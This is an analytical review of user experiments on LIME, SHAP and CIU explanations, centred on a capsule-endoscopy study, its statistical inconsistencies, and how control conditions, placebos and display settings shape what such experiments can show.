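The experiment was a web survey supervised by one of the researchers. After spoken and written instructions, participants studied four pictures labelled with the network's output to learn the difference between bleeding and normal tissue. They couldn't look at these pictures again.

Participants then decided, without help, whether each of 16 new pictures showed bleeding. Next they judged the same pictures with their group's highlights added. Because the unaided round always came first, part of any improvement could be due to seeing the pictures a second time.

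Participants did not see the network's decision in either round, which made the highlights harder to interpret. A LIME or CIU highlight should mark the lesion in a bleeding picture and healthy tissue in a normal one, so participants had to work out which of the two an outlined area showed. After the second round, they rated their satisfaction with the explanations from 0 to 5.

In the last task, participants saw 12 other pictures, each with a highlight as its explanation, and had to say whether the explanation was correct. Five were incorrect. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision-Support System in Medical Domain* (Knapič, Malhi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, describes these errors as a "bias" that the researchers had introduced. Neither version explains how they produced the incorrect highlights. Guessing at random would score 6 out of 12 on average,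 and accepting every explanation would score 7.

The researchers waited until the end to ask participants about their background and whether they had understood the explanations, so that these questions wouldn't influence the earlier answers.

### The hypotheses and the tests

Knapič and colleagues set out seven hypotheses:

1. The LIME group will decide better with explanations than without.
2. The SHAP group will decide better with explanations than without.
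3. The CIU group will decide better with explanations than without.
4. People with CIU explanations will make more correct decisions than people with LIME explanations.
5. People with CIU explanations will make more correct decisions than people with SHAP explanations.
6. People with CIU explanations will be better at telling correct explanations from incorrect ones than people with LIME explanations.
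7. People with CIU explanations will be better at this than people with SHAP explanations.

All four hypotheses that compare methods predict a win for CIU, which Främling, the paper's last author, created.

The researchers tested each hypothesis with a t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with how much individual scores vary. The test produces a p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The researchers counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.05.

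The paper reports both a two-tailed and a one-tailed p-value for each comparison. The two-tailed p-value counts large differences in either direction. The one-tailed p-value counts only those in the direction the hypothesis predicts, so it is half as large when the result goes that way.

### Decisions with and without highlights

| Group | Mean correct of 16, without explanation | Mean correct of 16, with explanation | Two-tailed p | One-tailed p |
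|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 13.95 | 14.15 | 0.738 | 0.334 |
| SHAP | 14.05 | 13.40 | 0.464 | 0.232 |
| CIU | 14.30 | 14.90 | 0.158 | 0.079 |

No group's decisions changed significantly. Each group made 320 decisions per round. With highlights, the CIU group got 12 more right than before, the LIME group 4 more, and the SHAP group 13 fewer.

The one-tailed p-value for SHAP should be about 0.77 instead of 0.232, because Hypothesis 2 predicted an improvement but the SHAP group got worse.

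The LIME group's median, or middle score, fell from 15 to 14.5 although its mean rose, while the SHAP group's median rose from 14 to 15 although its mean fell. A SHAP median of 15 with a mean of only 13.40 implies that some people did very badly with the highlights, even though at least half the group made no more than one or two mistakes. The researchers suspect that SHAP's display confused people. It may have confused a minority, but the averages don't show that it confused the group as a whole.

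The CIU group's median rose from 14 to 16, so more than half of its members got every picture right with highlights. Those people could not have scored higher, however good the explanation was.

CIU does somewhat better when the groups are compared with each other. With highlights, the CIU group averaged 0.75 more correct decisions than the LIME group (two-tailed p = 0.120, one-tailed p = 0.059) and 1.50 more than the SHAP group (two-tailed p = 0.073, one-tailed p = 0.036). The one-tailed result against SHAP is the only comparison of decisions that is significant at the 0.05 level, and the SHAP group's decline contributed slightly more to it than the CIU group's improvement. The CIU group had also scored highest before anyone saw highlights, and this early advantage accounts for nearly half of its lead over the LIME group.

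### Understanding, satisfaction and time

| Outcome | LIME | SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of explanations judged correctly, of 12 | 8.85 | 8.65 | 10.25 |
| Mean satisfaction, 0 to 5 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 3.75 |
| Mean minutes to complete the study | 15.57 | 23.18 | 16.30 |
| Participants who said they understood, of 20 | 16 | 16 | 18 |

Knapič and colleagues tested every pair of methods on these outcomes. The table below gives the two-tailed p-value first and the one-tailed p-value in brackets.

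| Outcome | CIU and LIME | CIU and SHAP | LIME and SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations judged correctly | 0.018 (0.009) | 0.073 (0.037) | 0.827 (0.414) |
| Satisfaction | 0.000 (0.000) | 0.144 (0.072) | 0.0135 (0.007) |
| Minutes | 0.633 (0.317) | 0.0166 (0.008) | 0.011 (0.005) |
| Said they understood | 0.389 (0.195) | 0.389 (0.195) | 0.999 (0.499) |

The CIU group's advantage over the LIME group in judging explanations is the strongest result among the seven hypotheses and the only one significant on a two-tailed test. The CIU group led the SHAP group by more (1.60 explanations, compared with 1.40 over the LIME group), but the p-value was higher, which suggests that scores varied more in the SHAP group than in the LIME group.

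Someone who accepted every explanation would score 7. The LIME and SHAP groups scored only slightly above that, and the CIU group scored clearly above it. The score counts both correct explanations that people accepted and incorrect ones that they rejected, so CIU participants may have been better at spotting errors or simply readier to accept correct highlights. The researchers describe them as better at recognising incorrect explanations, but the combined score can't establish this.

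The methods differed more in satisfaction ratings than in correct decisions. Participants were much less satisfied with LIME than with CIU or SHAP, yet the LIME group, using its highlights, made slightly more correct decisions on average than the SHAP group.

SHAP participants took about seven minutes longer than the others. Knapič and colleagues suggest that SHAP explanations required more concentration and were harder to interpret. The red and green display makes this plausible, but the times cover the whole study, including the pictures that people judged unaided. The same difference would have appeared if the people in the SHAP group were simply slower and more careful.

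In their comments, participants asked for the important areas in some pictures to be marked more precisely, and for highlights to cover more of the picture. They also wanted explanations in words and a way to interact with the method to find out more.

The researchers also looked for traits that correlated with good decisions. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. More satisfied participants made more correct decisions in the SHAP group (0.482, p = 0.031) but fewer in the LIME group (−0.519, p = 0.019). Knapič and colleagues suggest that LIME participants who decided well also recognised that LIME could be better. Older LIME participants also made fewer correct decisions (−0.451, p = 0.046), and SHAP participants who said they understood the explanations made more than those who did not (0.522, p = 0.018). No correlation was significant in the CIU group.

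These patterns are weak evidence. The researchers calculated 42 correlations and five passed the 0.05 threshold, but about two would be expected to pass by chance.

### Where the paper disagrees with itself

The most important contradiction is in the p-value for the best result, the difference between CIU and LIME in judging explanations. The table of hypothesis tests gives a two-tailed p-value of 0.018. The text gives 0.120 and describes the difference as not significant, but the discussion describes it as significant. The table is probably right, because its two-tailed value is exactly twice its one-tailed value of 0.009. Someone probably copied 0.120 by mistake from the comparison of CIU and LIME on correct decisions, which has that p-value.

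The SHAP group's average for judging explanations is 8.65 in the table and 8.47 in the text. The average of 20 whole-number scores must be a multiple of 0.05, so 8.47 can't be the average for the full group. It could be the average of 19 scores that add up to 161, and a twentieth score of 12, the maximum, would bring the average to exactly 8.65. The lower figure may date from a draft that left out one participant, but this is a guess.

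Other slips matter less:

- The LIME group's correct and incorrect decisions with highlights average 14.15 and 1.80, which add up to 15.95 instead of 16. One missing answer would explain this.
- LIME's one-tailed p-value of 0.334 for hypothesis 1 isn't half of its two-tailed value of 0.738.
- The text credits SHAP participants with greater understanding than LIME participants, but 16 of 20 said they understood in both groups.
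- The discussion describes the SHAP group's scores as relatively low both with and without explanations. Without explanations, the SHAP group actually scored slightly higher than the LIME group.
- The correlation between time and correct decisions in the SHAP group is 0.480, with a p-value of 0.840. A correlation that large in a group of 20 would have a p-value of about 0.03, so the correct figure is probably 0.048.
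- The number of samples for SHAP is 2,500 in one place and 3,000 in another.
- The researchers estimate that LIME would need 1 hour 45 minutes for all 354 test pictures. At 11.4 seconds each, it would need about 67 minutes. The estimates for SHAP and CIU are too high by a similar proportion.

Both the 8.47 and the misplaced 0.120 were already in the earlier version of the paper and remained after peer review. In comments the journal published with the article by Knapič and colleagues, the three reviewers asked for clearer figures, a table comparing the methods and more references, among other things. None questioned the statistics, the number of participants or the conclusion about CIU.

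### The abstract beside the results

According to the abstract, CIU "performed better than both LIME and SHAP methods" in supporting decisions and being understandable. The CIU group had the highest averages for correct decisions, judging explanations and satisfaction. But on two-tailed tests, its lead in correct decisions was not significant over either of the other groups, nor was its improvement over the unaided round. The evidence that CIU was more understandable is stronger in the comparison with LIME than with SHAP. The abstract omits the results section's repeated statements that some differences were not significant.

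The paper's conclusion goes further, stating that explanations "proved to increase the number of correct decisions" in two of the three groups, LIME and CIU. The p-values for those groups were 0.738 and 0.158, so the results don't prove an increase. The highlights may still have helped, since an experiment with 20 people per group can easily miss a modest benefit.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), an independent review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, gives a less favourable account of the experiment. Saliency maps highlight where in a picture a network found its evidence. The review lists the experiment as finding no benefit for people classifying the pictures and no difference between the types of highlight. This is a fair summary of the decisions, but it leaves out CIU's advantage over LIME in judging explanations, because Müller excluded tasks in which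 people evaluate explanations, along with measures of satisfaction and understanding.

Null results are common in this kind of research. Of the 47 studies in the review that compared saliency maps with no explanation, 70% found no effect on at least one measure or in at least one condition, 55% found a benefit and 30% found a harm. Many studies found more than one of these. Müller argues that saliency maps can help when the main problem is locating something, and are otherwise of limited use. A small lesion in a bowel picture is easy to overlook, but participants classified 87% to 89% of the pictures correctly without help, so most of them apparently had little trouble finding the lesions.

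### Limits the researchers acknowledge

Knapič and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one set of medical images, did not test the explanations in a real-life setting, and tested lay people instead of doctors. They attribute the use of lay people to a lack of time, although earlier in the paper they present it as a deliberate choice. They recommend that future studies include physicians who work in diagnostics.

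They also recommend repeating the experiment with more people, partly because this could give "more statistically meaningful" results. This recommendation reflects their evidence more accurately than the abstract does.

No group saw the network's decision without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether highlights would help people more than the decision alone. This gap in the design is missing from the paper's list of limitations.

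## Choosing the control conditions

An experiment measures the effect of an explanation by comparing people who saw it with people in a control condition, who saw something else. The choice of control determines what a difference between the groups means. Studies of LIME, SHAP and CIU can use three main controls. In the unaided condition, participants see only the case. In the AI-only condition, they see the case and the model's prediction. In the placebo condition, they see the case, the prediction, and random or irrelevant content in the format of a real explanation.

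### What each control isolates

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Prediction with explanation, against unaided | The effect of the whole system |
| AI-only, against unaided | The effect of the prediction |
| Prediction with explanation, against AI-only | The added effect of the explanation |
| Placebo, against AI-only | The effect of showing anything that looks like an explanation |
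| Real explanation, against placebo | The effect of the explanation's content |

These comparisons can give very different answers within one experiment. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 people to work out the missing panel in a series of visual puzzles. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own, then saw an explanation and could change it again. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. All of the improvement came from the AI's answer, and the explanations raised only people's confidence. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would find a gain of nearly 12 percentage points and might wrongly credit the explanations with it.

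Everyone in that experiment saw the explanation last, so Cohen and colleagues also assigned 100 people at random to five separate conditions. Unaided participants solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The groups that saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probabilities to the answer made no significant difference.

People who see an explanation can still do better than an AI-only control group. When Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from a law-school admission test, those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw an explanation written by a language model got 72.5%. The AI's own accuracy is another useful benchmark, and it needs no extra participants. In this study the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so the group with explanations also did better than the AI alone. In *Human Decision-Making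 with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation, and lower among those who read explanations written to persuade.

Without an AI-only condition, in which participants see the prediction but no explanation, even a clear improvement in their judgement is hard to interpret. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment in which five anaesthetists judged a patient's risk of low blood oxygen during surgery, either unaided or with a model's prediction and SHAP explanations. The results suggested that the system could improve their judgement, but nobody saw the prediction alone, so the experiment gives no evidence that the explanations contributed.

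*Explanations are a Means to an End* gives a theoretical reason to expect the added effect to be small. The paper defines the behavioural value of an explanation by comparing two groups that both see the case and the prediction, only one of which also sees the explanation. For a perfectly rational person this value would be zero, because the explanation is calculated from the case and the prediction and adds no new information. Any gain over the AI-only condition has to come from helping people notice or use information they had already been shown.

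### Two meanings of "no explanation"

According to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), most experiments compare explanations with a "no explanation" condition, and some add a condition with no AI. The label "no explanation" is ambiguous, and researchers from the same group have used it for both conditions.

In the capsule-endoscopy experiment, Knapič and colleagues used "no explanation" to mean the picture alone, with no output from the network. A year earlier, three of the four researchers had used it to mean a recommendation without reasons, in a loan experiment reported in *Explainable Agents for Less Bias in Human-Agent Decision Making* (Malhi, Knapic and Främling, 2020). Each of 65 people considered 15 loan applications, and a model recommended approving or rejecting each one. Twenty people saw only the recommendation, 25 also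 saw a LIME explanation, and 20 also saw a SHAP explanation. Four of the recommendations were biased, and the researchers counted how often people overrode them, so the control group had to see the recommendations too.

The conditions with explanations also differed, since participants in the bowel experiment never saw the network's classification. The loan experiment therefore tested the effect of adding reasons to a recommendation, while the bowel experiment tested the effect of adding a highlight to an image. A review that groups both as "explanation compared with no explanation" would combine two different effects.

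The difference matters a great deal when the model is very accurate. At its validation accuracy of 98.58%, the network in the bowel experiment would get about 15.8 of the 16 test pictures right. The best group of participants, who saw CIU highlights, averaged 14.90. Showing participants only the network's label, "bleeding" or "normal", might therefore have led to higher scores than any of the explanations did.

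It might not have, because people don't always follow a model that is better than they are. Cohen and colleagues told their 27 puzzle-solvers that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet they scored only 49.8% after seeing its answers, with about a fifth fewer mistakes than before. The bowel participants averaged about 14.1 correct answers and 1.9 mistakes without help. If the label had also removed a fifth of those mistakes, they would have scored about 14.5, which is higher than the LIME and SHAP groups scored with highlights but lower than the CIU group. To match the CIU group, the label would have had to remove about 42% of the mistakes. That is plausible for a network that is almost never wrong, but Knapič and colleagues don't report how it did on the 16 pictures.

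If participants can get nearly every answer right by copying the network's label, they have no reason to look at the highlight, and the experiment would mostly measure how willing they are to follow the network. This is a reason to hide the label, but a highlight can give it away. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) warn that an explanation that only encoded the prediction would let people guess the prediction perfectly without teaching them how the model works. If highlights for "bleeding" usually covered one small spot, for example, while highlights for "normal" spread across the picture, participants could read the network's answer from the shape of the highlight, and any improvement would be due to the hidden label. An AI-only control avoids this problem because every participant already has the label. Colin and colleagues instead showed explanations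 during training and removed them for the test.

### What a placebo adds

An explanation may help because of what it contains, or because it makes people slow down, pay attention or trust the AI more. The AI-only control can't separate these effects, because it removes both the content and the display. The 2018 survey describes an experiment in which people were more willing to grant a request if it came with a reason, even a reason that conveyed nothing. The survey therefore suggests placebo explanations as a baseline for studies of explainable AI.

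The mere presence of an explanation can have a large effect. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. By that estimate, the choice of words accounted for only 3 of LIME's 10 points. The confidence intervals overlap (7 to 13 points for LIME, 3 to 10 for random words), so even those 3 points are uncertain. Perhaps any highlighting made people more willing to accept the AI's prediction, which would help in a task they did badly on their own.

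Placebos also affect trust. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) cites a study in which meaningless numbers presented as an explanation led both AI experts and non-experts to trust a system too much. Shymanski and colleagues review an experiment in which placebo explanations made people agree with an AI classifier much more often than no explanation did. In another, placebos increased trust when people believed a human had written them, but not when they believed a machine had. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested written explanations of SHAP values for forecasts of a household's electricity use, and found that including the text raised the judges' confidence, whatever it said. The judges were language models, so people may react differently. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that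 almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will seem satisfying compared with no explanation. If that is right, the satisfaction ratings in the bowel experiment can rank the three methods but can't show that any of them is good.

A placebo can't replace the AI-only condition, because it can make participants less accurate. Colin and colleagues gave some participants highlights that marked whatever naturally stood out in a photograph, regardless of the model. In two of the three tasks, these participants were about 5% less accurate at predicting the model's answers than people who had trained without explanations. In the third task they were 2% more accurate. A method that beats a placebo that lowers accuracy may still be no better than the prediction alone. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends a baseline without explanations in every study, and a second baseline,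 such as random explanations, when the study compares methods.

### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Two linked experiments, both of which included LIME and SHAP, show how much the choice of controls and measures can matter. The same three professional fraud analysts took part in both, so the results are not evidence about lay users, though the designs would work with them.

The analysts reviewed purchases from a large online retailer. A model scores each purchase for fraud risk, and the retailer automatically accepts those with low scores and rejects those with high ones. The analysts decide about the purchases in between, where the model is least certain. Both experiments used real past purchases, so the researchers knew which were fraudulent.

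Jesus and colleagues ran the 2021 experiment in three stages. The analysts first reviewed 200 purchases with only the usual data about the customer and the order. They reviewed another 200 with the model's score added, and then 300 with explanations from each of three methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a feature-attribution method for models built from decision trees. All the explanations had the same format, a list of the six most influential features in red or green. Half of the purchases were fraudulent.

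Accuracy was 62.0% when the analysts saw only the data, and fell to 51.0% when they also saw the score. When explanations were added, it was 58.6% for LIME, 59.7% for SHAP and 56.5% for TreeInterpreter. Without the data-only stage, all three explanation methods would have appeared to raise accuracy by 6 to 9 points, and a researcher might have recommended them all. With that stage included, the explanations seem to have recovered only part of the accuracy lost when the analysts saw the score. The fall from 62.0% to 51.0% was significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.10 (p = 0.08), but the partial recovery was not.

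In 2022, Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with several changes. They restored the real 15% fraud rate among reviewed purchases, used 500 purchases per condition, and let analysts pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they could at work. They also added two placebos. One listed features picked at random from those available to the model. The other listed irrelevant details of the purchase, such as the customer's middle name or the number of cents in the price.

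The table gives accuracy for both experiments. Its middle column estimates what the 2021 accuracy would have been if 15% of purchases had been fraudulent. The estimate weights the share of fraudulent purchases that analysts caught by 0.15 and the share of honest purchases that they approved by 0.85.

| What the analysts saw | 2021, 50% fraud | 2021, reweighted to 15% | 2022, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
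| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| With random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% |
| With irrelevant details | not tested | not tested | 81.2% |

In 2022 the score significantly improved accuracy, and no explanation significantly changed it further. Random features did as well as real explanations. The real explanations did raise confidence, though the increase for SHAP was not significant. Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Confidence with the placebos was about the same as with the score alone, which suggests that the content of the real explanations reassured the analysts without improving their accuracy.

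### Base rates and the cost of mistakes

Accuracy is a poor measure when one outcome is rare. When 15% of purchases are fraudulent, someone who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts did in any condition.

Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used a measure called percent dollar regret, which is the revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions as a percentage of what it would earn if every decision were right. They based the costs on past purchases and conversations with the analysts. A legitimate $100 purchase is worth $400 to the retailer, because the customer will probably spend another $300 in future. Blocking it costs $80 on average, from a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing the $300 in future spending. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, because the retailer loses the goods, pays a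 fee, and risks attracting more fraud and penalties from card companies.

Suppose two analysts each review ten $100 purchases, eight honest and two fraudulent, and each judges eight of them correctly. Perfect decisions would earn $3,200. One analyst blocks two honest purchases and loses $160, a regret of 5%. The other approves both frauds and loses $600, a regret of about 19%.

An analyst who approves everything also does badly on this measure. If all purchases had the same value, that analyst's regret would be about 13%, worse than in any of the experiment's conditions, which ranged from 8.9% with the score alone to 11.6% with LIME. Analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy but the worst regret. They wrongly blocked fewer honest customers than analysts with the score alone (8% compared with 12%), but they also caught fewer frauds (39% compared with 49%), and a missed fraud costs more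 than a wrongly blocked customer. None of the differences in regret was significant, even when the researchers tried other plausible costs.

The capsule-endoscopy experiment has the same weakness, since it counts correct answers, which gives equal weight to a missed lesion and a false alarm, although a patient would probably not consider them equally serious.

### Why the two experiments disagree

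Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of the 2021 experiment by Jesus and colleagues. They say the earlier paper attributed a significant increase in accuracy to explanations, but that paper reports no significant difference between any explanation and the score alone. Neither experiment found that adding explanations to the score reliably improved accuracy. Their results differ on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2022.

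The fraud rate explains part of this. Fraud analysts are used to approving most purchases, and that habit leads to more mistakes when half the sample is fraudulent. In the reweighted column, all three explanation methods beat the data alone, which reverses the main result from 2021. But the score condition is still the worst, so the fraud rate can't be the whole explanation.

After reweighting, the score condition also differs most between the experiments, by about 10 points, while the others differ by 3 points or less. The data-only figures nearly match, but partly by coincidence, because in 2022 the analysts caught more frauds and also blocked more honest customers. Jesus and colleagues tested the score on only 200 purchases, and an accuracy of around 50% in a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Chance in which purchases were sampled could explain much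 of the difference in the score condition. The analysts' extra experience and their new option of consulting a senior colleague may explain some of the rest.

The analysts in both experiments always saw the data first, then the score, then the explanations, so neither experiment can separate the effects of these conditions from those of practice, boredom and familiarity with the task. The faster decisions that came with the score in both experiments could partly be due to practice.

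The conclusions are also limited because only three analysts took part. Hundreds of decisions per condition can show fairly precisely how those three behaved, but little about how much analysts vary. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the organisation had no other analysts available. They also mention that the analysts spent little time with each explanation and got no feedback, and might have learned to use the explanations better with practice. Researchers who study lay users can avoid most of these problems, since they can recruit enough people to run every condition at the same time and assign each person to one at random.

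### Making a placebo for highlights and for CIU

A placebo for a list of features is fairly easy to make, as the fraud experiment shows, but one for highlights on pictures is harder. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, made one for an experiment in which 1,058 people guessed a person's age from a photograph. Their software picked a point near the edge of the picture, scattered 50 blurred spots around it, and coloured them on the same scale as the real highlights. People who saw real or random highlights also saw the same model's prediction. Guesses were wrong by an average of 10.0 years unaided, 8.4 with the prediction alone, 8.0 with real highlights and 8.7 with random ones. The prediction helped, but the differences between the last three conditions were not significant.

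These random highlights mostly fell on the background, so attentive participants could tell that something was wrong. One remarked that the model seemed to be "picking inaccurate locations". With any placebo, there is a risk that participants notice the flaws and the results reflect their reaction to a broken system. In the fraud experiment, the analysts rated the quality of their information lower with the placebos than with no model output, even though the placebo conditions gave them the same data plus a score.

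For the bowel pictures, a researcher could use a placebo that highlights randomly chosen patches, matching the number, size and outline of those in the real highlight. Some placebos would touch the lesion. If the software divides a picture into 50 patches, the lesion covers two of them and the placebo marks ten, this will happen 36% of the time. Keeping the placebo away from lesions would prevent this, but it would then point people to the wrong place, and a real highlight could do better just by not being misleading. Random placement is probably the better choice if the researcher reports how often the placebo touches the lesion.

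Another option is a highlight that depends on the picture but not on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) found that a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model, produces images that look much like real explanations. Colin and colleagues used a placebo of this kind, which marked whatever stands out to the eye. Such a highlight suits tests of whether people understand the model, because it contains no information about the model. It could fail badly in a test of decisions about bowel pictures, because a red lesion stands out and the placebo would show people where to look.

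A researcher could also run LIME, SHAP or CIU on an untrained copy of the network, which would give each method a placebo in the same style as its real explanations. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses untrained networks to test whether explanations depend on what a model has learned. The placebo may not work for CIU on pictures. If blanking a patch hardly changes the untrained network's output, no patch will pass CIU's threshold and CIU will highlight nothing.

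The five incorrect highlights in Knapič and colleagues' final task were close to a placebo, but participants only judged whether the highlights were correct. They never used them to decide whether a picture showed bleeding.

CIU's numbers pose a different problem because people can check them against the case. The refused loan applicant scored 0.37, against an average of 0.5, with Shapley values of +0.15 for savings and −0.28 for the repayment record. Swapping these two values makes a convincing placebo because they still add up to −0.13, the difference between the applicant's score and the average. But swapping CIU's utilities would tell an applicant with the highest possible savings that those savings are close to the worst possible, which the applicant would not believe.

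Swapping only the importances is less obvious, but it can contradict the prediction. Savings would then have a CI of 0.7 and a CU of 1, and the repayment record a CI of 0.3 and a CU of 0.1. These values give a score of 0.73, and an applicant whose most important feature is perfect should have been approved. The researcher would need to choose cases in which the swapped importances still fit the outcome. This might be worth the effort, because a placebo with false importances and true utilities would test whether people use the importances at all.

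A simpler way to make a placebo is to show the explanation from another case. Its numbers will be realistic and its format will be right. If it comes from an applicant with the same outcome and similar values, it will also be hard to spot. However, the more alike the two applicants are, the more of the true explanation the placebo will contain.

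## Equalising settings and display across methods

Control conditions can show whether an explanation helped. But when two groups see explanations from different methods, a difference in how the groups perform could come from the methods themselves, the settings the researchers chose, or how the explanations are displayed. If people do better with CIU highlights than with LIME highlights, CIU may have found better regions, but the researchers may also have run LIME with too few samples or drawn CIU's outlines more clearly.

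Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, criticise the habit of treating an explanation method as a single object. LIME has three parts that a researcher can change separately: how it divides a case into features, how it samples altered copies, and how it turns the results into an explanation. The researcher also chooses how to display the explanation. An experiment that tests all of these together on people can't show which part succeeded or failed.

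### What the bowel participants saw

Knapič and colleagues showed both the LIME and CIU groups a yellow outline, while the SHAP group saw green and red patches for both "bleeding" and "normal". With only two classes, the second set of patches repeated the first with the colours reversed, so the SHAP group had more to read but no extra information.

The researchers suggest that participants understood CIU better because its display was less complex than SHAP's and its regions were more accurate than LIME's. The accuracy of the regions is a property of the method, but the display can be changed, so participants might have understood SHAP just as well if it had used a yellow outline.

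CIU therefore appeared as a region highlight much like LIME's. Participants saw no utility values, no bars comparing importance with utility, and no statements about why the network chose one class over the other. The experiment tested whether the regions CIU picked, using one group of settings, helped people more than LIME's regions in the same format or SHAP's in a busier format. It did not test the separation of importance from utility, which is Främling's main argument for CIU.

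### Settings that differed

| | LIME | SHAP | CIU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per picture | 2,500 | 2,500 or 3,000 (the paper gives both) | About 50 |
| Number of patches in the picture | Not reported | Not reported | 50 |
| Limit on what to highlight | At most 10 patches | Not reported | Threshold of 0.01 |
| Display | Yellow outline | Green and red, both classes | Yellow outline |

The limit on what each method could highlight may have mattered most. LIME could outline at most ten patches, while CIU could outline every patch that passed its threshold.

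*ciu.image* (Främling, Knapič and Malhi, 2021) describes the CIU software and applies it to the same bowel pictures. Blanking one patch at a time can miss the bleeding when several patches show it, so the developers added an "inverse" option that blanks everything except one patch. In a picture with bleeding, this picks out the patches with blood. CIU highlights nearly everything except the black corners in a normal picture, because all the tissue is normal.

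Knapič and colleagues don't mention the inverse option, but they used the same software, threshold and number of patches, so their CIU highlights probably looked like this. If so, the size of the outline revealed the network's answer, which the researchers had not shown. LIME's ten-patch limit would have made its outlines less revealing. Some of CIU's lead in correct decisions may therefore come from this setting.

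Differences in settings could also have affected the final task, in which participants judged whether explanations were correct. The incorrect explanations may have been easier to spot with one method than with another, since an outline far from an obvious lesion is easier to reject than one that narrowly misses it. The correct explanations only had to partly mark the right areas, so if LIME's correct outlines were looser than CIU's, they would have looked more like mistakes and made the task harder for the LIME group. In a fairer test, researchers would create every error by the same rule, such as moving the highlight a fixed distance from the lesion, and ask people outside the study to rate how obvious each error was.

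### Comparing speed

CIU took 8.5 seconds per picture and LIME took 11.4, but the times come from different set-ups. CIU ran in R on a laptop, while LIME and SHAP ran in Python on a computing cluster.

With 50 patches, CIU needs to run the network 51 times, once for the original picture and once for each patch. LIME ran it 2,500 times. If running the network took up nearly all the time, each run lasted about 0.17 seconds on the laptop and 0.005 seconds on the cluster. The comparison was therefore unfair to CIU, which still finished sooner on a much slower set-up.

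Främling and colleagues provide a better comparison because they ran CIU and LIME in R on the same laptop. CIU took less than 7 seconds per bowel image, and LIME took about 100. For a photograph of a cat, CIU took 30 seconds and LIME took 344. They did not time SHAP.

Even on one computer, a slow implementation can make a fast method look slow. *The (black) art of runtime evaluation* raises the question of whether researchers are comparing algorithms or implementations. *py_ciu_image* presents a Python version of CIU for images, so researchers could now run all three methods in one language on one machine. They could then report how many times each method runs the network, as well as how many seconds it takes. They should also decide in advance how stable the explanations need to be, since LIME can finish sooner by taking fewer samples.

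### Ways to equalise the methods

One remedy is to show every method's output in the same template. Jesus and colleagues did this in the fraud experiment so that differences in appearance would not influence the analysts. The explanations still differed in content. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features across all its explanations, compared with 89 for SHAP and 107 for TreeInterpreter, and one feature appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations. The researchers suspect that this repetition is why the analysts liked LIME least. A shared template is meant to preserve such differences, because they come from the methods themselves.

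A shared display template leaves out whatever doesn't fit it. A list with one number per feature can show a LIME coefficient or a Shapley value, but not both importance and utility from CIU. A researcher could combine these two into contextual influence, but participants would then no longer see them separately.

For images, researchers can run every method on the same patches and highlight the same number of patches or the same total area. If every highlight covers 10% of the image, the highlights differ only in location, and users can't guess the network's answer from their size. But if a lesion covers only 2% of the image, every method has to include patches that it ranks as unimportant. In a normal image, where all the tissue supports the answer, 10% is a nearly arbitrary choice.

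The settings need equalising too. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* warns that a new method will look better than it is if its competitors have poor settings. Giving every method its default settings doesn't prevent this. Jesus and colleagues found that the defaults worked for SHAP and TreeInterpreter but LIME needed adjustment. When Främling and colleagues ran LIME with default settings on the bowel pictures, it produced no result for the normal pictures or for many of the bleeding ones, and its fit was usually below 0.001.

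Researchers could instead tune every method to the same target for fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour. They could measure fidelity, for example, by blanking the highlighted patches and recording how much the output changes. Tuning takes many more runs of the network, and the choice of measure can favour one method. Blanking patches one at a time would suit standard CIU, which calculates importance that way.

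Before the study, researchers can also have the displays checked by people who don't know which method produced each one. The checkers could describe what each display seems to mean, rate how hard it is to read, and guess the network's answer. If they guessed correctly from CIU's outlines but not from LIME's, the researchers could fix the problem before recruiting anyone else. This check requires extra people, and anyone who knows the methods well may recognise them without labels.

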